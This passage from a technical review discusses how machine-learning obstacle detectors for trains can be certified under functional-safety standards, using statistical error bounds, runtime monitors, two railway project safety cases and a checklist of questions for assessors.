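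Kaindl and Kramer reply that conventional software usually comes with no failure probability, only evidence that its developers followed the rules. A classifier with a proven bound therefore gives an assessor more information about failures than conventional software does, but that does not make it less risky. Bensalem and colleagues point out that engineers can make conventional software extremely reliable because they have a specification to work from, and they consider such reliability unlikely for machine-learning models. A railway operator may know that its classifier misses at most one obstacle in 1,000 and have no such figure for its signalling software, although the signalling software is probably far safer.

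Braband and Schäbe count the classifier's errors toward the allowed rate of random failures because functional safety standards require a system to be predictable. Conventional software meets this requirement when strict development rules make its remaining faults negligible. A classifier can be predictable only statistically, so part of the allowed failure rate must be reserved for its errors. The assessor must understand the model before accepting this allocation. Developers must disclose the theory behind it, and the assessor checks the model against established science and other models, as they would a formula for a train's braking distance.

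To show why a good summary figure is not enough, Braband and Schäbe use four small data sets that Anscombe constructed in 1973. Fitting a straight line to each gives almost the same statistics, but the line describes only one set properly. One of the others follows a curve, another contains an outlier that distorts the line, and in the last a single extreme point determines the slope. For neural networks, they cite a theorem that a network with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function if it has enough units. This doesn't complete the check, because the theorem proves only that suitable weights exist, and training on a finite sample may not find them.

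Their condition is stricter than a bound from test data requires, because the binomial limit holds whether or not anyone understands the network. Understanding the network becomes necessary when a claim goes beyond the sample, as in their two-class example, which assumes a normal distribution.

The same distinction partly answers a challenge they set other researchers. The challenge is to state the assumptions under which anyone can argue that a classifier meets a given safety integrity level (SIL), given only points in a plane that belong to two sets and no knowledge of the process that produced them. If developers have enough points to hold out 30,000, and the classifier makes no errors on those, they can show with 95% confidence that it meets the least strict numerical limit for SIL 4. They still have to defend the assumption that future points will come from the same source and fulfil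 the development duties of SIL 4.

Pai gives two reasons for departing from aviation practice and including the classifier in a numerical fault tree. First, fault-tree arithmetic works with any well-defined probability, and the long-run share of wrong answers is such a probability. Second, the tree is used only to set requirements. But the second reason doesn't show that an assessor may use the same tree to accept the finished system. For acceptance, the tree needs a miss probability measured over complete demands.

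The case for including the error probability is stronger than the case against it. In the freight-train study, missed obstacles dominated the hazard rate, so leaving them out would omit most of the known risk. But the probability should replace only the claim that no systematic fault remains, which nobody can make for a classifier. If developers know that the classifier overlooks people in orange clothing, they should correct this even when the total hazard rate is within the limit. The conventional software that loads the network and passes on its outputs still has to follow the usual rules.

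### What a provable guarantee would take

Bensalem and colleagues also favour a probabilistic view of safety, but they argue that existing methods cannot deliver provable guarantees for systems with learned components. Constraint solvers can prove properties of small networks exactly, and approximate methods reach about 10,000 hidden neurons, but networks in practical use have millions. Sampling methods can handle larger networks, but many estimate only how stable the network's answers are near known images. Other tests try to activate as many parts of the network as possible, but their coverage scores correlate only weakly with actual defects.

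Their proposal has two steps. Engineers first analyse and test the whole system, including the interactions between its parts. They then analyse the learned component in detail and work out how its guarantee carries over to the system. At both levels the guarantee has this form:

*P(error ≤ ε) > 1 − δ*

The link between the levels depends on whether the classifier's failures are correlated with failures elsewhere. If they are independent, one error probability over all the classifier's inputs is enough. If they are correlated, the analysis needs a guarantee for each input. For example, heavy rain can both hide an obstacle and lengthen the braking distance, so multiplying the average probabilities of late detection and weak braking could understate the risk.

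For the component, Bensalem and colleagues combine the network with a run-time monitor. The monitor groups recorded inputs, or the network's internal signals for them, into clusters and encloses each cluster in a box. It accepts a new decision that falls into a box where the network's recorded decisions were good, and rejects one that falls into a box where they were bad. One guarantee bounds the error probability inside each box, and another bounds the probability that a future input falls outside all the boxes. Bensalem and colleagues leave combining the two guarantees to future work.

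A simple combination is possible but requires many tests. Suppose there are 100 positive boxes, and developers test each with 300 fresh encounters and find no errors. For a joint confidence of 95%, δ for each box is 0.0005, which gives a limit of 2.5% for each box and so for all accepted inputs. If the developers instead ignore the boxes and draw the same number of accepted encounters, 30,000, at random from use, the limit is 0.01%.

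An ordinary acceptance test thus already provides the kind of guarantee that Bensalem and colleagues want. Their criticism is fair for the verification and coverage methods they review, but goes too far if it extends to a random test of a fixed classifier. Such a test still depends on assumptions about sampling that no mathematical proof can establish. Bensalem and colleagues acknowledge that a statistical guarantee is weaker than a proof that failures cannot occur, but they consider such a proof infeasible in an uncertain environment.

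### What the standards permit

None of the documents in the table lets a developer install a classifier merely because its error bound is low enough. Committees are still working on several of them, so the developer and the assessor should agree at the start which editions apply.

| Document | Edition | Position on a learned classifier |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508, general | 2010; third edition expected in early 2027 | Marks AI for fault correction as "not recommended" at SIL 2 to SIL 4 |
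| EN 50126 and EN 50129, railways | 2018 | Require a risk analysis and a safety case, without rules for machine learning |
| EN 50716, railway software | 2023 | Describes the challenges of AI in general terms in an annex |
| ISO 26262, road vehicles | 2018 | Covers malfunctions and controls software faults by process |
| ISO 21448, road vehicles | 2022 | Covers inadequate performance without a malfunction |
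| ISO/PAS 8800, road vehicles | 2024 | Sets out a safety lifecycle for AI, without specific safety requirements |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469, general | 2024 | Gives guidance on AI and functional safety, without requirements |
| UL 4600, autonomous products | 2023 | Requires a safety case, without numerical requirements for each SIL |
| EASA concept paper, aviation | Issue 2, 2024 | Proposes to link safety objectives to the model's measured performance |
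| SAE G-34/EUROCAE WG-114 standard, aviation | Unpublished in 2025 | Will cover the development of aircraft systems with machine learning |

Braband and Schäbe conclude that the entry in IEC 61508, which looks like a ban, concerns programs that alter a control system after a fault and so make it unpredictable. They read the entry together with the explanation in part 7 of the standard, which is about AI that forecasts faults, corrects them and supports maintenance. A fixed classifier that detects obstacles performs a planned function instead. This reading fits the wording, but it leaves the standard with no rule for such a classifier, which doesn't amount to permission.

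Even on the strict reading, developers may use a technique marked "not recommended" if they justify it during safety planning and the assessor agrees. The freight-train detector, which has a SIL 3 limit, would need that agreement, but the single-channel detector with a THR of 10⁻⁵ per hour would not, since the entry doesn't apply at SIL 1.

The gap is wider for railways. Zeller and Schnitzer (2025) write in *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems* that neither IEC 61508 nor EN 50126 yet addresses how to develop and assure machine-learning models. EN 50129 allows arguments from redundancy only for random hardware faults, but the 3oo3 design of Gleirscher and colleagues multiplies the miss probabilities of classifiers, whose errors are systematic. An assessor who applies EN 50129 literally can reject this multiplication, even if tests show that the channels rarely fail together.

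Gleirscher and colleagues would therefore certify the train's reaction to an obstacle under the conventional railway standards and evaluate the detector under UL 4600, which applies to autonomous products of all kinds. Since UL 4600 contains no numerical requirements for each SIL, they add their own hazard-rate calculation. This division is sensible, but UL 4600 can't supply the missing approval. Braband and Schäbe note that its 2019 draft explained what a developer has to argue but not how to argue it, and that it warned that conformance did not guarantee a safe vehicle.

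The road-vehicle standards avoid much of the dispute over systematic errors. A classifier that runs as programmed and misses a pedestrian in fog has not malfunctioned, so this hazard falls under ISO 21448 rather than ISO 26262. Developers can measure how often this happens without having to call it a random failure. ISO/PAS 8800 extends this work to AI in four phases: choosing and designing the AI system, specifying and collecting data, analysing safety, and verifying and validating the result. Developers still have to derive the permitted error probability themselves.

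ISO/IEC TR 5469 covers all industries, but as a technical report it sets no requirements. An applicant can therefore use it to organise an argument but not to claim compliance. ISO and IEC have been preparing a technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, as its successor.

In aviation, Pai expects authorities to require a link between an aircraft's safety objectives and the performance of its learned components. The concept paper from EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, proposes such a link for systems that assist people or work with them. It does not explain how to derive valid requirements from an objective, which measures to choose or what values to accept. Pai tried to fill this gap with the calculation for the braking aid, parts of which informed the joint SAE and EUROCAE committee.

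Braband and Schäbe suggest that a simple conventional device with the required SIL could check every dangerous decision and ensure safety on its own. The classifier would then need no SIL, and the existing standards already allow this arrangement without new rules for AI. For obstacle detection, though, the device would have to find every kind of obstacle that the THR covers. A railway with such a device would need the classifier only for extra range or smoother braking.

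### How two railway projects argued their case

The German project safe.trAIn produced an example safety case for a driverless regional train that detects obstacles by machine learning. Its argument starts from a list of 22 "AI safety concerns", such as inaccurate labels and overfitting, which can make conventional safety methods ineffective. As Zeller and Schnitzer describe, the team went through the relevant concerns in this way:

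1. Break the concern down into goals for the particular train. Lack of robustness, for instance, includes fog and heavy rain for a regional train but not for a vehicle inside a factory.
2. Set a requirement that someone can verify, if possible with a threshold.
3. Assign the requirement to a development phase and choose a method that produces the evidence.
4. Let experts judge whether the evidence is sufficient.

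The project found suitable methods for most concerns, but could not show that it had dealt with four of them: differences between synthetic and real images, unreliability in corner cases, uncertainty, and changes in the data during operation. It did not address uncertainty, and it knew of methods for handling changing data but had not applied them to the train. All four concerns directly affect a hazard-rate bound. For example, if synthetic obstacles are easier to detect than real ones, a flawless test on synthetic obstacles does not bound the probability of missing a real one on the railway line.

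The team also excluded changes in the meaning of what the detector learns, because people will not evolve during the lifetime of a train. This is reasonable for people, but new types of vehicle will appear at level crossings, so the safety case has to cover them elsewhere, most naturally under changes in the data.

Zeller and Schnitzer admit that it may be unclear how a concern affects the safety of the whole system, so experts have to set many thresholds by judgement. Their paper contains no hazard rate, so a train could pass every threshold without anyone knowing how often it misses an obstacle. A calculation from the THR would make some thresholds less arbitrary, such as the share of obstacles that labellers are allowed to overlook.

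The second project, ARGO, inspects trains rather than driving them. *Safety Considerations for Use of Artificial Intelligence in Train Maintenance* (Walter and Hegemann, 2024) describes a Deutsche Bahn robot that photographs the underside of high-speed trains so that software can search the images for damage. If the software misses a crack, an unsafe train could return to service. Since images of real defects are rare, the project considers networks that learn what an undamaged train looks like and give unusual images a high anomaly score.

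Walter and Hegemann examine the three grounds on which European railway regulation lets an applicant accept a risk:

- **Codes of practice.** They apply EN 50716 to the conventional software, although the robot is neither a signalling system nor part of a train. The supplier has to follow every mandatory technique for the SIL and justify leaving out any highly recommended one, and an independent assessor checks this. For the learned model, they found no comprehensive set of rules.
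- **A similar system already in use.** A Finnish scanner and a Swiss measuring train also look for defects, but they assist inspectors and nobody has shown that they could replace them.
- **An explicit estimate of the risk.** This ground remained, and the project used it to develop its own safety requirements.

The published requirements cover the quality of the work rather than a numerical risk. Qualified maintenance staff label the images and may answer "uncertain", so they don't have to guess. If the project uses synthetic damage for both training and testing, it must generate the two sets by different techniques. Otherwise the network may learn to recognise the technique instead of the damage.

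The project also aims to limit the number of test conditions. Ten conditions with four values each have 1,048,576 combinations. Walter and Hegemann suggest testing every pair of values at least once, which usually takes only a few dozen tests. This finds faults well because many software failures come from one or two conditions. But it gives no useful bound on the hazard rate, because the tests are few and not a random sample.

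The part of the plan closest to a hazard-rate calculation is a "shadow experiment", in which the robot and a human inspector examine the same trains. The aim is to show that the new process is at least as safe as the old one. Walter and Hegemann leave open whether a defect that only the robot finds may compensate for one that only the inspector finds.

If the defects are equally dangerous, such compensation is justified, and the comparison needs only the defects that one of the two finds and the other misses. Suppose there are 20 of these and the robot finds 15. If both were equally good, the robot would find 15 or more only about 2% of the time. Defects that both miss count equally against both, so they don't affect the comparison, but they do affect the hazard rate because the robot's miss probability includes them. A shadow experiment can therefore support a claim that the robot is at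 least as safe as an inspector without showing that either meets a numerical limit.

### Where the number enters the safety case

Shubinsky, Rozenberg and Schäbe (2024), in *Methods for Ensuring and Proving Functional Safety of Automatic Train Operation Systems*, explain that a railway safety case reports both a technical result and how the manufacturer managed quality and safety during development. They want the evidence about management because other kinds are hard to obtain. Testing takes too long even for SIL 2. Simulation could be faster, but developers would have to prove that the model matches the real system and repeat the work after every change. There are few experts on automatic trains, and experience with such trains is still limited.

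Evidence about the development process is necessary, but there is no accepted way to convert it into a lower miss probability. Good records of reviews and training runs make the measured figures more credible. They could enter the calculation only as support for a prior in a Bayesian assessment, and the assessor would have to state how much weight to give them. A developer who uses them this way should also show the result without the prior.

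Both railway projects use diagrams to keep such arguments in order. In goal structuring notation, which Walter and Hegemann adopt, the claim to be proved stands at the top of a tree. Developers divide it into smaller claims until each rests on a piece of evidence. For the single-channel detector from the worked example, one claim in the tree could be:

*With 95% confidence, version 3 of the detector causes the hazard at most 4.8 × 10⁻⁶ times per hour in its operational design domain (ODD).*

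Below this claim stand the observed demand rate, the test result and the hardware failure rate. Next to it, the safety case needs claims that the bound takes for granted:

- The THR of 10⁻⁵ per hour accounts for everyone the detector has to protect.
- The test encounters represent the ODD, and their labels are correct.
- The conventional software follows the rules for its SIL.
- The train stays within the ODD or goes to a safe state.
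- The installed version is the one the developers tested, and operators record its misses.

If one of these claims is false, the bound may not apply to the train in service, even if the arithmetic is correct. The claims also depend on one another. For example, if the operator permits travel in light snow, the claims about the ODD and the test encounters both need new evidence, even though the detector has not changed. A tree that records these dependencies shows an assessor which evidence to request again.

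A large argument tree is not necessarily complete. Zeller and Schnitzer mention a published safety case for a car that detects pedestrians in a very restricted ODD. Its argument was huge, but it was still unclear whether it was complete and detailed enough. An assessor should therefore follow the developers' tree and also look for reasons why its top claim might be false.

### Questions for the assessor

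The next table lists questions that can reveal such reasons, each with an answer that should stop the approval until the developers have better evidence.

| Question | Answer that would fail |
|---|---|
| Whom does the THR protect? | "The people on the train," although the detector also has to protect people at level crossings. |
| Where does the demand rate come from? | "We counted fallen trees and rocks," although the THR also covers people and vehicles. |
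| What counts as one test? | "One image. We have 30,000 of them, from 300 obstacles." |
| How did you choose the test encounters? | "We collected the most difficult cases and didn't weight them." |
| Who saw the test results before the final test? | "The developers, who trained on the missed images and then repeated the test." |
| How do you find obstacles that the labellers overlooked? | "We check every image on which the classifier and the label disagree." |
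| Why do you multiply the miss probabilities of the channels? | "Different teams trained the networks." |
| When did you choose the confidence level? | "After the test. At 95% the detector would have failed." |
| Which errors do you know about, and why are they still there? | "We didn't look into them, because the total is below the limit." |
| What does the train do outside its ODD? | "The network notices when it is unsure," with no test of how often it does. |
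| Which version did you test? | "The previous one. Since then we have only trained it further." |
| How will you learn of a missed obstacle in service? | "The driver will report it," on a train without a driver. |
| What does the bound leave out? | "Nothing. It covers the whole system." |
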